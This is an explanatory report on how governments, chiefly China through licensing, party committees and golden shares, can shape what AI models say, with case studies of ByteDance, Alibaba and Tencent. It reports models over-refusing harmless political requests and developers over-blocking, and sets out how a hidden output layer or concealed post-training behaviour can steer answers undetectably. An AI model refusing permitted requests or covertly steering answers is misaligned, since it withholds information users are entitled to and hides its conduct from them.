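# How state shareholdings, party committees and licensing shape the values of AI models

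## How a government can influence what an AI model says

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China build chatbots on these models. The company that develops a model decides, deliberately or by neglect, what the model should say, favour, avoid or refuse. These decisions are the company's value choices, and its rules for declining requests are its refusal policy.

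Some governments pass laws about AI models, some hold shares in the firms that develop them, and some are large customers of those firms. In China, the ruling Communist Party keeps an organisation inside many private firms. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on the misuse of training methods for censorship, observes that states usually cannot develop models directly and so work mainly through the firms that can. Any claim of state influence therefore has two parts: a point in the model's development where somebody made a value choice, and a way the government could influence that choice.

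### Where value choices enter a model

The question "Is China an autocracy?" passes through five stages before a user reads an answer, and each of them can change it.

The first is the selection of training text, the documents from which a model learns language and facts. Developers filter this text with lists of banned words and websites, or with a smaller model that scores each document. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested how the choice of text affects a model's description of China's political system. They further trained copies of Llama 2, a model that the American company Meta had trained on little Chinese text, on different sets of Chinese documents. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, and so did a copy trained on general Chinese web text. A copy trained on state-controlled news that the government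 had not scripted called the country a hybrid. The copy trained on government-scripted articles rejected the label of autocracy and cited China's "people's democracy". On a wider set of questions asked in Chinese, training on 6,400 scripted articles was enough to make the answer more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

Post-training comes next, and turns a predictor of text into an assistant. People write example answers, and graders compare pairs of the model's own answers. The developer trains a second model to predict the graders' preferences, then adjusts the main model until the second model scores its answers highly. If graders are instructed to prefer "people's democracy" to "one-party state", the model will drift towards the first term, whatever text it was trained on earlier. Ball and Hackemann point out that a developer can steer a model just by choosing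 sympathetic graders and briefing them carefully.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement. R1 skipped the reasoning it normally prints and gave the Chinese government's position that Taiwan has always belonged to China. They found such behaviour in the downloadable version too, which runs without the company's filter, so the behaviour must come from training.

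Many developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company trains its models to follow them and tests whether they do. Users and business customers can override the defaults but not the hard rules. For the autocracy question, such rules would settle whether the model should give a verdict, set out the dispute or decline to answer. OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec.

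When the finished model goes into a product, the operator can add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally does not see. Adding one line ("describe political systems in the terms their governments use") could change the answer within minutes, with no retraining. Ball and Hackemann attribute abrupt political shifts in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to such edits. The method is crude. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also set off antisemitic replies.

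The last stage is the output filter, separate software that blocks or withdraws an answer. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the company's filter. Software checks each user's question against a keyword list. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another DeepSeek model with a list of safety standards, and that model's review determines whether the service retracts the exchange. Most of the standards would be familiar at any AI company, such as not helping with crime or inventing medical advice, but one requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". A frank answer about autocracy could pass the first four stages and still be removed here. Filters are not unique to China. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes one on ChatGPT's website that withholds answers flagged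 for violence, sexual content or self-harm.

Later stages are easier to change, but the changes have shallower effects. Refiltering the training text requires training the model again, while editing a system prompt takes almost no work. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a filter affects only the provider's own service, while a restriction inside the model is present in every copy. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

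### The channels and the rights they give

A government can influence these stages through seven channels. The table gives the usual legal position, but the exact rights depend on the country and the contract.

| Channel | Legal right | Stages it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Appoint and dismiss the board, and through it the management | All five |
| Minority shares | Vote in proportion to the holding; sometimes nominate a director | None directly; written rules, if they come before the board |
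| Golden share | Special rights out of proportion to the holding, such as a board seat or a veto | Whatever the special rights cover |
| Party committee | Organise party members inside the firm; in state-owned firms, discuss major decisions before the board does | Post-training and written rules, through members in management |
| State funding | Enforce the conditions of the grant, loan or investment | Mainly training text, where the state supplies data or computing power |
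| Government purchasing | Set the terms of the contract; decline to buy or to renew | System prompt and filter of the version sold; earlier stages if all customers share one model |
| Licensing leverage | Grant, refuse or withdraw permission to release, export or sell | All five, if the conditions cover data as well as answers |

Shares alone give a government limited control over what an AI model says. A minority shareholder has no right to tell engineers which answers to reward. In many countries a holder with more than a quarter or a third of the votes can block changes to the company's constitution, but shareholders rarely vote on chatbot answers. A golden share removes the need for a large stake by attaching special rights to a tiny one. Chinese state entities hold stakes of this type, of about one per cent, in units of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and of the e-commerce group Alibaba.

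The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and China's Company Law obliges firms to accommodate its activities. In a private company, the party committee's formal task is to promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law. The committee owns no shares and has no shareholder's vote, so its influence depends heavily on who sits on it. A committee secretary who also runs content policy has much more influence than one who organises study sessions.

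State investment is so common in Chinese technology that, on its own, it is little evidence of government influence over a company's models. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that Chinese authorities set up an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. A purchasing contract is easier to interpret because its terms are written down and the supplier can refuse it, though it loses the business.

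Licensing gives a government the most far-reaching influence. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator, a developer must use lawful training data, screen and retrain its model against illegal content, and pass a security assessment before offering a public chatbot. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, counted 611 services and 306 apps that had completed registration by November 2025. A licence can also give the government influence over matters it does not mention. For example, a ministry that controls exports of a model has no formal authority over the model's opinions, but the developer still has a reason to keep the ministry satisfied.

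### Four grades of evidence

Holding a right and using it are different things, and the cases in later sections vary widely in what the public record can prove. Four grades keep them apart:

1. Documented instruction: a record that the government told the firm to change something.
2. Binding rule: a law, licence condition or contract term that the firm must meet.
3. Matching behaviour: the model answers as the state would wish.
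4. Formal power alone: the government could intervene, but no record exists that it did.

Few state instructions to AI developers are documented. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* quotes one of the better examples, the CAC's account of an enforcement campaign that ran from April to July 2025. The CAC says the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. By this account, the state influenced both the first stage, the choice of data, and the last, the blocking of content. But the agency was reporting its own success, and its account includes no tests of the models before and after the campaign.

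The clearest case of a binding rule is Article 4 of the 2023 rules, which requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values", the official list of values the party promotes, and bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. The text establishes a duty but does not show how fully any given firm meets it. Firms also had some part in writing it. An earlier draft required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The Carnegie Endowment describes how scholars and companies, including the search firm Baidu, successfully pressed for softer terms.

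R1's reply on Taiwan is an example of matching behaviour. A state shareholder has formal power alone if it has a board seat but there is no record of its director doing anything about a model.

The grades rank the strength of the evidence that a government acted. They do not measure the effect on the model, since a firm can ignore an instruction, and a model's output can match a government's views even if the government never gave an instruction. The most convincing case would include both a documented instruction and a measured change in the model soon afterwards.

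### Why behaviour does not reveal the channel

Anyone with a list of questions can test a chatbot, so most published research looks at whether models' answers match a government's preferences. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures, and separated outright refusals from answers that left information out. They found censorship across the models, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. It usually took one of these two forms, rarely both. The pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show at what stage the censorship was introduced or why.

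An observer who sees only a model's answers cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid the word "autocracy" or its operator uses added software to suppress it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) shows this with a model that gives the next word w the probability P(w) in some context. Software running on top of the model can multiply each probability by exp(λs(w)), where s(w) is a score for the word and λ is the strength of the push, and then rescale the results to sum to one. Setting s(w) = (1/λ) log(Q(w)/P(w)) produces any desired probabilities Q(w) exactly, provided the original model gave some chance to every word that Q allows. A model trained to produce Q without added software would look identical from outside.

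Researchers can learn much more when they have access to the model itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares versions of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen from before and after post-training. The researchers adjusted the earlier version until its internal activity matched the later one's on harmless prompts. The two still diverged sharply on prompts sensitive in China, while the same procedure on Llama 2 produced no such gap. This suggests that the difference arose in post-training. The researchers do not call the behaviour deliberate, because the comparison does not show what anyone intended.

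Intention is harder to establish, because a firm that pleases a government may have any of several motives. The law may require it to, or it may go further than the law requires out of fear. Liu and colleagues point out that developers have good reason to over-block if they can be punished for letting something through but not for blocking too much. The firm may also want sales. Ball and Hackemann suggest that developers facing the cost of separate regional versions could apply the strictest country's rules to everybody. Or the firm's staff may believe the views expressed in the model's answers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which measures how models treat news about their own makers, cites evidence that part of the political difference between models follows their creators' ideology, and notes that a model can reflect its maker's views unintentionally.

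A model's answers may also favour a government without anyone intending it. Waight and colleagues found more than 3.1 million documents in a public training collection that shared long passages with Chinese state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language portion, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% were on known government or news sites; the rest had spread across the web. American commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, though Beijing neither owns nor licenses their developers. Solomon Messing, a co-author, found the same pattern when he reran the tests on current models. Fortune (2026) noted that none of this shows that Beijing set out to manipulate the American companies. Caution can also look political. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda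 Engine?* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 refuses political requests with negligible harmful intent.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations. Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to four Chinese and five non-Chinese models. Asking in English did not remove most of the gap in refusals between the two groups, as it should have if Chinese-language training text were the cause. The gap also shrank on the 30 least sensitive questions, where it should have persisted if the cause were weaker technology or different customers. The one Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect refused far less than the later ones, though its academic origins might account for that. Liu and colleagues kept each request the same except for the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China than when it was abroad or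 fictional, which general caution cannot explain.

Regulation looks like the best single explanation of the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Neither pair of tests proves this, as both sets of researchers acknowledge, and even proof would not separate the effects of the different channels of state influence. A large Chinese developer may answer to the CAC, host a party committee, have a state shareholder and sell to ministries at the same time. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the party brought technology companies under control between 2020 and 2022 with fines, antitrust cases and stricter rules, and in some cases state entities also took board seats. Attributing a model's answers to the board seat rather than the fine would require comparing two firms under the same regulator, only one of which has a state shareholder, or testing a single firm before and after the state bought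 a stake.

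## ByteDance and its Communist Party committee

ByteDance's products in China include the video app Douyin, the news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") and the chatbot Doubao. The company has had a party committee since 2017, and its party secretary has also served as its editor-in-chief. ByteDance is therefore a useful example of what a party committee does in a private technology firm, although most of the public record concerns news and video rather than chatbots.

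### What a party committee may decide

The three-member rule comes from Article 30 of the party's constitution, in the translation published by China Daily (2023). With approval from the party level above, the members form a branch, a general branch or a committee, depending on their number. Members elect a committee for three to five years and submit their choice of secretary to the level above for approval.

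State law adds little to this. Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) refers to the party's constitution and requires companies to provide "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities. Article 19 of an earlier version, in China Daily's *Companies Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), has almost the same wording.

Neither text gives a private firm's committee a vote on the firm's products. Under Article 33 of the party constitution, the committee's tasks are to carry out party policy, oversee the firm's compliance with the law, lead the trade union and promote the firm's "healthy development". The same article gives committees in state-owned firms the much greater power to "discuss and decide on major issues". *From Party Policy to Law* (Zeng, 2026) notes that every state-owned firm now has a party branch. Party rules translated by the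 American think tank CSIS require a full committee once a state-owned firm has more than 100 party members.

Recent policy still distinguishes between state-owned and private firms. SinoInsider's *Analyzing the CCP's strategy and goals behind 'modernizing' Chinese enterprises* (2025) summarises a plan for reforming company management. In state-owned firms, the plan seeks to clarify which major decisions belong to the party committee. In private firms, it calls for "communication mechanisms" between the party organisation and management, and for stronger teams of party members.

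Overseeing compliance with the law is still a broad task. The 2023 rules on generative AI require chatbots to uphold core socialist values, so a committee has a formal reason to ask how its company's model answers political questions, although it has no formal power to order a change.

Any influence the committee has comes through its members. The party constitution obliges each party organisation to carry out decisions from the level above, even if it has asked for them to be revised. A manager who sits on the committee therefore answers to the party as well as to the chief executive, and the party can punish disobedience. In *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, a Hoover Institution report, Johnson (2023) considers the party's main means of controlling business to be its internal disciplinary body, which investigates corruption and disloyalty.

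### The closure of Neihan Duanzi

Jinri Toutiao uses a recommendation algorithm to predict what each user will want to read and rank articles accordingly. In its early years, the algorithm favoured gossip and crude jokes. In *China's king of titillating content Jinri Toutiao issues apology*, a South China Morning Post report from April 2018, Meng and Dai describe a meeting at which investors asked the founder, Zhang Yiming, about this. He told them that viewing fell sharply whenever the company tested more international news, science or technology. ByteDance also ran Neihan Duanzi, an app devoted to off-colour jokes.

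On 29 March 2018 the state broadcaster CCTV criticised advertisements on Toutiao. On 4 April the media regulator announced "rectification measures" against the app. The authorities then ordered the company to close Neihan Duanzi and to withdraw Toutiao from app stores for three weeks, though existing users could still read it. At about four in the morning on 11 April, Zhang Yiming published an apology.

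China Media Project, a research group that translated most of the letter, compares it to the political self-confessions of an earlier era. Zhang Yiming wrote that content on the joke app had conflicted with core socialist values. He blamed the company's weak grasp of the "four consciousnesses", Xi Jinping's slogan demanding loyalty to the party and to him as its leader. He also admitted straying from "public opinion guidance", the party's term for its control of news. He said the company had put too much emphasis on technology and had not recognised that socialist values must guide technology.

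He then made four promises about bringing "correct values" into the company's technology and products:

1. **Party building.** ByteDance would strengthen its party work and teach all its staff, not only party members, about the four consciousnesses, core socialist values and public opinion guidance.
2. **Performance reviews.** The company would assess each line of business on social responsibility. A product manager would then have a reason to turn down a change that attracted more viewers but also official criticism.
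3. **State media.** Toutiao would distribute more content from "authoritative media", which means outlets the party controls. China Media Project takes this as a sign that leaders disliked algorithms that hid official news from users who showed no interest in it. Engineers could fulfil such a promise by moving state outlets up the rankings whatever the predicted interest.
4. **Algorithms and reviewers.** ByteDance would give its editor-in-chief more responsibility, correct flaws in its algorithms and automated checks, and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

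Meng and Dai report a further promise, to ban permanently any creator whose posts went against "community values".

The order to close the app is documented, and the app disappeared. The evidence that the algorithm changed is much weaker. Zhang Yiming promised in his letter to correct it, but he did not say which rankings would change or how anyone outside the company could check.

The order of events also suggests that the party committee had little influence of its own at this point. Johnson, citing the party newspaper Study Times, dates ByteDance's first party branch to October 2014 and its committee to April 2017. By the time the authorities closed Neihan Duanzi, the committee had existed for a year and had branches in the departments for content review, public affairs and technical support, but the app had kept publishing its jokes. ByteDance gave way when regulators threatened its access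 to users, and its concessions included stronger party building.

### The party secretary as editor-in-chief

Zhang Fuping joined ByteDance in 2016 as deputy chief editor of Toutiao and became chief editor a year later. After the 2018 crackdown he also began to appear in public as party secretary. According to Johnson, in 2020 the Beijing office of the CAC, the internet regulator, got ByteDance to set up an "internet content security committee", in which party members acted as "gatekeepers" for areas including editing, technology, products and marketing. The office also required a single post combining the jobs of party secretary, editor-in-chief and vice-president. In April 2021 Zhang Fuping joined the board of the ByteDance unit in which state entities had taken a one per cent stake.

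A private firm's party secretary has no formal authority over what its app publishes, but can gain it by also serving as editor-in-chief. With both posts, Zhang Fuping could tell staff to take down a video in his role as editor, and the company's records need not mention the party. An outsider would struggle to tell a party decision from an ordinary editorial one.

Johnson quotes Zhang Fuping as wanting to carry correct politics and values "into every business and product line". Taken literally, that would include Doubao, but Johnson gives no date for the remark and does not connect it to a chatbot.

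Johnson's account does not link the committee to any decision about training a language model. His chapter on ByteDance mentions no committee meeting about training either a language model or a recommendation algorithm. The closest connections he describes are the content security committee, whose remit included technology, and ByteDance's membership of a research institute run by the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper. One of the institute's aims is "using mainstream values to control the algorithm", but its field is the media. Johnson's report dates from September 2023, just after China's rules on generative AI took effect, so it predates most of Doubao's development.

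Sources on the committee's internal work are limited, and some have been deleted. Johnson found that accounts of party activities at ByteDance had disappeared from the website of a Beijing internet industry association. In *TikTok, ByteDance, and their ties to the Chinese Communist Party*, a submission to the Australian Senate, Lee, Luttrell and colleagues (2023) recovered some deleted material from web archives but said they could not independently verify the public records they used. Johnson was one of the submission's four authors, so it does not independently confirm his report.

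The US Justice Department made a stronger claim in a September 2020 filing, quoted in a Heritage Foundation paper in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the record* (2023). The filing describes a committee "through which the CCP exercises influence at the company", but the quoted sentence gives no example of a decision the committee influenced. A month earlier, TikTok and ByteDance had told a US court that no foreign government owned a significant interest or held any rights or powers in ByteDance. Johnson calls this misleading. On a narrow reading, though, the companies' statement and the Justice Department's could both have been true in 2020, because a party committee can influence managers without owning shares or having a legal right to decide anything.

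The evidence of instructions from the regulator is better. In December 2022, after protests against China's Covid lockdowns, the CAC told technology companies to censor more protest content. Johnson cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on insiders' accounts, that the CAC also told ByteDance to hire more censors. The CAC could give that order whether or not ByteDance had a party committee.

### Party organisations at other AI developers

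Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, also has a party secretary with an executive post. In 2023 Johnson identified him as Shao Xiaofeng, a former public security official who was also executive vice-president of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. Johnson lists many services that Alibaba provides to the party and the state, including cloud computing for the police and an app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. The list shows that Alibaba works closely with the state, but it includes no language models and does not show who decides what Qwen will refuse.

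The three-member rule also applies to Baidu, the speech technology company iFlytek, and the model developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Since the party has about 100 million members, a Chinese technology firm with hundreds of employees is likely to have at least three. Each of these firms therefore probably has a party organisation, but that is not evidence that the organisation has taken part in a training decision.

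### Does party building change how firms behave?

The most detailed study of the question, *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021), looks at company charters, the documents that set out how a firm is run. In 2015 the party began requiring state-owned firms to write its role into their charters, and officials later circulated a template with ten clauses. Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen for charter amendments of this kind between 2015 and 2018.

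About 90% of the state-owned firms had complied. So had almost 6% of the private firms, to which the policy did not apply. The private firms mostly chose the clauses that cost them least, as the adoption rates show:

| Charter clause | State-owned adopters (901 firms) | Private adopters (145 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sets up a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
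| Management consults the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Top executives also sit on the committee | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| The chairman is also party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

The clause on board consultation is the most significant for private firms, because it lets the party committee comment before directors decide. Only 53 private firms in the study, about 2%, adopted it.

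Lin and Milhaupt also found that private firms were 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points more likely to change their charters if a director or chief executive had held a government or party post of at least middling rank, a large effect when the average probability was below 6%. Each additional percentage point of shares held directly by the state added about 0.3 points. State shareholding was also associated with more intrusive clauses. Among the private firms that changed their charters, those with ten percentage points more state ownership adopted roughly half a clause more from the list of ten. Political connections barely predicted which clauses a firm chose.

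They conclude that private firms used the charter changes mainly to signal loyalty, without giving the party a real role in management. Adding a reference to the party constitution places almost no burden on a firm and may please officials whose approval it needs.

This finding has limits, some of which Lin and Milhaupt acknowledge. They measured what charters contained, but a firm may ignore a clause, or consult its party committee without a clause requiring it. Their data also end a year before December 2019, when the party leadership and the government called on private firms to set up party committees. Large private firms adopted a mix of clauses closer to that of state-owned firms, so the average may understate the party's role in the biggest companies.

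They also see some substance in the campaign. In January 2017 a property company in Tianjin failed to win the two-thirds majority of shareholders it needed to change its charter. Officials responded by suspending such votes at firms where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares, which suggests that the wording mattered to them.

Lin and Milhaupt's study provides little direct evidence about the main AI developers, because iFlytek was the only one it examined. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu were not listed on a mainland exchange, and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist.

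Johnson argues that the party is absorbing the private sector, and that firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance have become "hybrid" entities under effective state control. His evidence includes the overlap between party and company posts, the retreat of both companies' founders, and agreements such as ByteDance's 2019 deal with the Ministry of Public Security to help promote the police. He thinks party committees control strategic decisions and influence how managers make smaller ones, but do not micromanage technology.

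It is hard to tell from two case studies whether the committees caused any of this. Both companies were prominent targets of regulators, and Johnson does not compare them with similar firms that had weaker party organisations. Even without a committee, ByteDance might have signed the same agreement with the police to keep its apps available.

Both accounts hold that a lack of state ownership does not make a private Chinese firm independent of the party. Lin and Milhaupt write that every Chinese company must stay on good terms with the party to prosper. They differ from Johnson over how much of the party's influence passes through its organisations inside private firms.

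The events of 2018 fit Lin and Milhaupt's view better, since ByteDance promised more party building when it needed to placate a regulator. The combined post that the Beijing CAC prescribed in 2020 supports Johnson's view better, because it gave the party secretary authority over content. At a company that develops language models, a similar arrangement would put the party secretary in charge of post-training or of the rules on what the model refuses.

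## The one per cent state stakes in ByteDance and Alibaba units

ByteDance has a state shareholder as well as a party committee. In April 2021 a state-owned firm took 1% of the group's main Chinese company and placed an official on its board. State entities later bought 1% stakes in units of Alibaba and Tencent, whose chatbots are Qwen and Yuanbao. Most accounts describe these stakes, known as golden shares, as a way to police news and video. They could also give the state influence over a chatbot, depending on which company in each group runs it and what the state's director has the power to decide there.

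### From selling state firms to reviewing content

Wei (2023), in *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies*, traces the idea of these small stakes to a reform agenda that Xi Jinping issued in 2013 with the stated purpose of reducing the state's role in the economy. The state would give up its majority holdings in media and other firms to private investors but keep some control through a small "special management share".

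By 2016 officials were applying the idea in the opposite direction, to private internet firms. Conventus Law (2016) reported that in April the media regulator said online publishers would come under a special management share system. In May a Bloomberg story in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, based on unnamed sources, described a plan to grant news licences in exchange for a board seat and at least 1% of a firm's shares. The state's representative could monitor and block content, but would receive no dividends and stay out of other business decisions. Global Voices' *China Mandates State-Private Management Model to Censor the Internet* (2016) cites a report in the magazine Caixin that video platforms would have to sell between 1% and 10% of their shares.

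The media regulator advised state buyers in guidance that year to demand a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report that The Irish Times republished in January 2023.

In May 2017 the CAC included special management shares in its rules for online news, translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017). Article 6 applies them to news services "meeting conditions", but leaves the details to later rules. Article 11 requires every service to have an editor-in-chief with overall responsibility for content, and to file the appointment with the internet regulator. A news licence lasts three years, after which the firm must apply again.

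### The stake in ByteDance's Chinese company

China restricts foreign ownership of internet services. Groups with foreign investors therefore often register a parent company abroad and keep their Chinese licences in a local company that they control by contract. ByteDance's parent is registered in the Cayman Islands. The state bought a stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, which holds some of the licences for Douyin and Toutiao, as Yang and Goh (2021) reported for Reuters.

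The buyer, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, has three state owners. A subsidiary of the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry set up, owns 40%. A Beijing city fund and a company under the state broadcaster own 30% each, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*.

Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* gives the price of the stake as 2 million yuan, or about $309,000. At the same time, the company raised its registered capital, the sum its shareholders commit to pay in, from 10 million to 200 million yuan. The state therefore paid 1% of the new capital, with no premium for Douyin's 600 million users. At that price, neither side can have seen the sale mainly as a financial investment.

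The parties registered the stake on 30 April 2021, but a source told Reuters (2021) that ByteDance had agreed to it in late 2019. The buyer was incorporated in July 2019, which fits that date. ByteDance also limited what the state bought. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that the group negotiated to keep the state out of the holding company that includes TikTok (*Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board*, BusinessLIVE).

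The state's nominee, Wu Shugang, became one of three directors. He had previously headed the CAC division that supervises online commentary. The fullest account of his rights is in The Irish Times, because the Financial Times had seen the company's charter and bylaws:

- Wu has a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the use of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay.
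- The company needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief.
- He can chair the company's "content safety committee" or choose who does.
- He can call a board meeting whenever he wishes.

These terms go well beyond the 2016 plan, which limited the state's representative to content. They do not give the state control, because the other two directors can outvote Wu on some issues. However, one of those two was Zhang Fuping, ByteDance's party secretary and editor-in-chief. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) found him listed as a director in corporate records.

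The clause quoted by the Irish Times requires Wu's approval to appoint an editor-in-chief. He can therefore block a candidate but not install one, although the newspaper describes him as having the right to appoint the editor. Dismissals also need his approval, so the company cannot remove an editor it finds too strict unless Wu, the CAC's official, agrees.

Shou Zi Chew, TikTok's chief executive, testified to the US Congress in March 2023. As The Wire China (2023) recounts, Representative Dan Crenshaw asked him whether he agreed that the Chinese Communist Party controlled TikTok. Chew said no, and Crenshaw then pointed to the government's golden shares in TikTok's parent, ByteDance. But the stake is in ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary, and owning part of a subsidiary gives no vote in the parent. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* lists the parent's directors that year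 as a co-founder and four people from investment firms.

Chew was less forthcoming about ByteDance's Chinese apps. According to a Tech Policy Press transcript, he told another member that TikTok does not promote or remove content on behalf of the Chinese government. When the same member asked whether Beijing had instructed ByteDance on moderating Douyin or TikTok while he was its chief financial officer, Chew replied that he had not been in charge of that.

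### Alibaba and Tencent

On 4 January 2023 an entity under the CAC-backed fund acquired 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology. Two people involved said the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser UCWeb. Regulators had earlier discussed 1% stakes with firms including Youku's operator, according to PYMNTS's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

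Lujiao also gained a director named Zhou Mo, which is the name of a mid-level CAC official. Zhou Mo's rights are unknown. The Irish Times quotes no charter or bylaws for Lujiao, and Alibaba did not respond to questions.

Tencent was still negotiating at that point. A person close to the company said it wanted a government entity from its home city, Shenzhen, to hold the shares instead of the Beijing-based fund. Tencent did not get that arrangement. Sayari dates the purchase to October 2023, and The Standard's *China takes stake in Tencent unit* identifies the buyer as Wangtou Zhicheng, which belongs to the CAC-backed fund. The buyer paid 600,000 yuan for 1% of Tencent's subsidiary Shenzhen Yayue Technology. Neither account mentions a state director at the subsidiary.

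### Which company runs the chatbot?

In each of the three groups, the state holds its stake in one company among many, and the state's director has a formal vote only in that company.

| Group and chatbot | Company with the state stake | State's director | Services that reports link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Beijing ByteDance Technology, renamed Beijing Douyin Information Service in 2022 | Wu Shugang, from April 2021 | Douyin, Toutiao |
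| Alibaba (Qwen) | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | Zhou Mo, from January 2023 | Youku, UCWeb |
| Tencent (Yuanbao) | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | None reported | None reported |

The reports on these stakes do not name the companies that registered Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao with the CAC, so they do not show whether a state director sits on the board of any company that runs these chatbots.

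An overlap seems most plausible at ByteDance, where the state bought into a company that holds licences for consumer apps. But ByteDance said in 2021 that this company related to only "some" of its Chinese video and information platforms. ByteDance's AI work also has its own management. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) places the new department alongside Douyin and two existing AI departments, Seed and Flow. Departments are not legal companies, though, so engineers in Seed could work for one ByteDance company while another holds Doubao's registration.

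If the Douyin company runs Doubao, its editor-in-chief and content safety committee may have authority over what the chatbot refuses to discuss, and the state's director would have a formal way to influence both. If another company runs it, the director would have to rely on informal influence over managers who work across the group.

Reports on the aims of the state stakes in Alibaba units mention video and a browser, but not Qwen. Accounts of the Tencent deal don't connect Yayue to Yuanbao.

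Corporate records alone can mislead. Sayari notes that Chinese records do not label golden shares, so researchers look for clues such as a 1% holding by a state-owned firm and the sudden arrival of a new director. Sayari itself seems to have misidentified the company in which the state holds its stake at the social media platform Weibo. It names Weimeng Chuangke, while Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names Weimeng, a separate company.

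The CAC-backed fund has also invested in AI developers, including SenseTime and CloudWalk. Yang and Goh do not mention a board seat or special rights in either company.

### Does one per cent give control?

The strongest evidence that a golden share can include a veto over content comes from Weibo, which had to describe the arrangement to its American and Hong Kong investors. According to Weibo, the state holder paid 10.7 million yuan for 1% of Weimeng in April 2020. The holder may appoint one of three directors and veto "certain matters related to content decision" and some future fundraising. Unlike the shareholders in the 2016 plan, it is also entitled to a proportionate share of the company's profits. Weibo says it still controls Weimeng, which is compatible with the veto because a veto only lets its holder block decisions.

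For ByteDance, the documents support Wu's seat, his votes, his approval of the editor-in-chief and his role on the content safety committee. A veto over individual items on Douyin is less certain. Wei attributes that claim to people close to the subsidiary, and the clauses quoted from the bylaws do not include such a veto.

Wei also reports, citing people involved in policy discussions, that Beijing took the stake partly to have a say in the fate of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, after Donald Trump tried to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. This is doubtful as the original motive, because Trump made his attempt in 2020 and ByteDance had agreed to the stake in 2019, if Reuters's source is right. The attempt may still have given Beijing a reason to complete the deal. By March 2023 the state's director was an official from the CAC's bureau for data security and algorithm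 governance, so his expertise was relevant to more than news.

None of these accounts describes a state director vetoing a post, rejecting an editor or intervening in an AI model. One Reuters source said Wu had an office at ByteDance but rarely attended meetings, and that the company usually dealt with the CAC directly. Even an unused veto can influence staff, who may avoid proposals they expect the director to block. That would be hard to detect from outside or to distinguish from ordinary fear of the regulator.

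For AI models, then, these stakes are formal power alone. At Alibaba and Tencent even the extent of that power is unknown.

The state also had considerable power over companies without owning shares in them. It forced ByteDance to close its Neihan Duanzi app three years before it owned any part of the group's main Chinese company. Jeffrey Towson, a former Peking University professor, said to Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the stake changed little, because involvement and control in Chinese media do not require ownership.

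### Shares in exchange for licences

Another reading is that firms accept the stakes to get permission to operate. ByteDance told the Wall Street Journal that its subsidiary had to adopt a special management share to get licences for its apps. A source told Reuters that officials had implied this to firms. Toutiao and three other news apps received licences within two years of agreeing to such stakes. These four cases cannot prove that the shares secured the licences, because there is no comparison with a firm that refused a stake, but they match the exchange that officials were planning in 2016.

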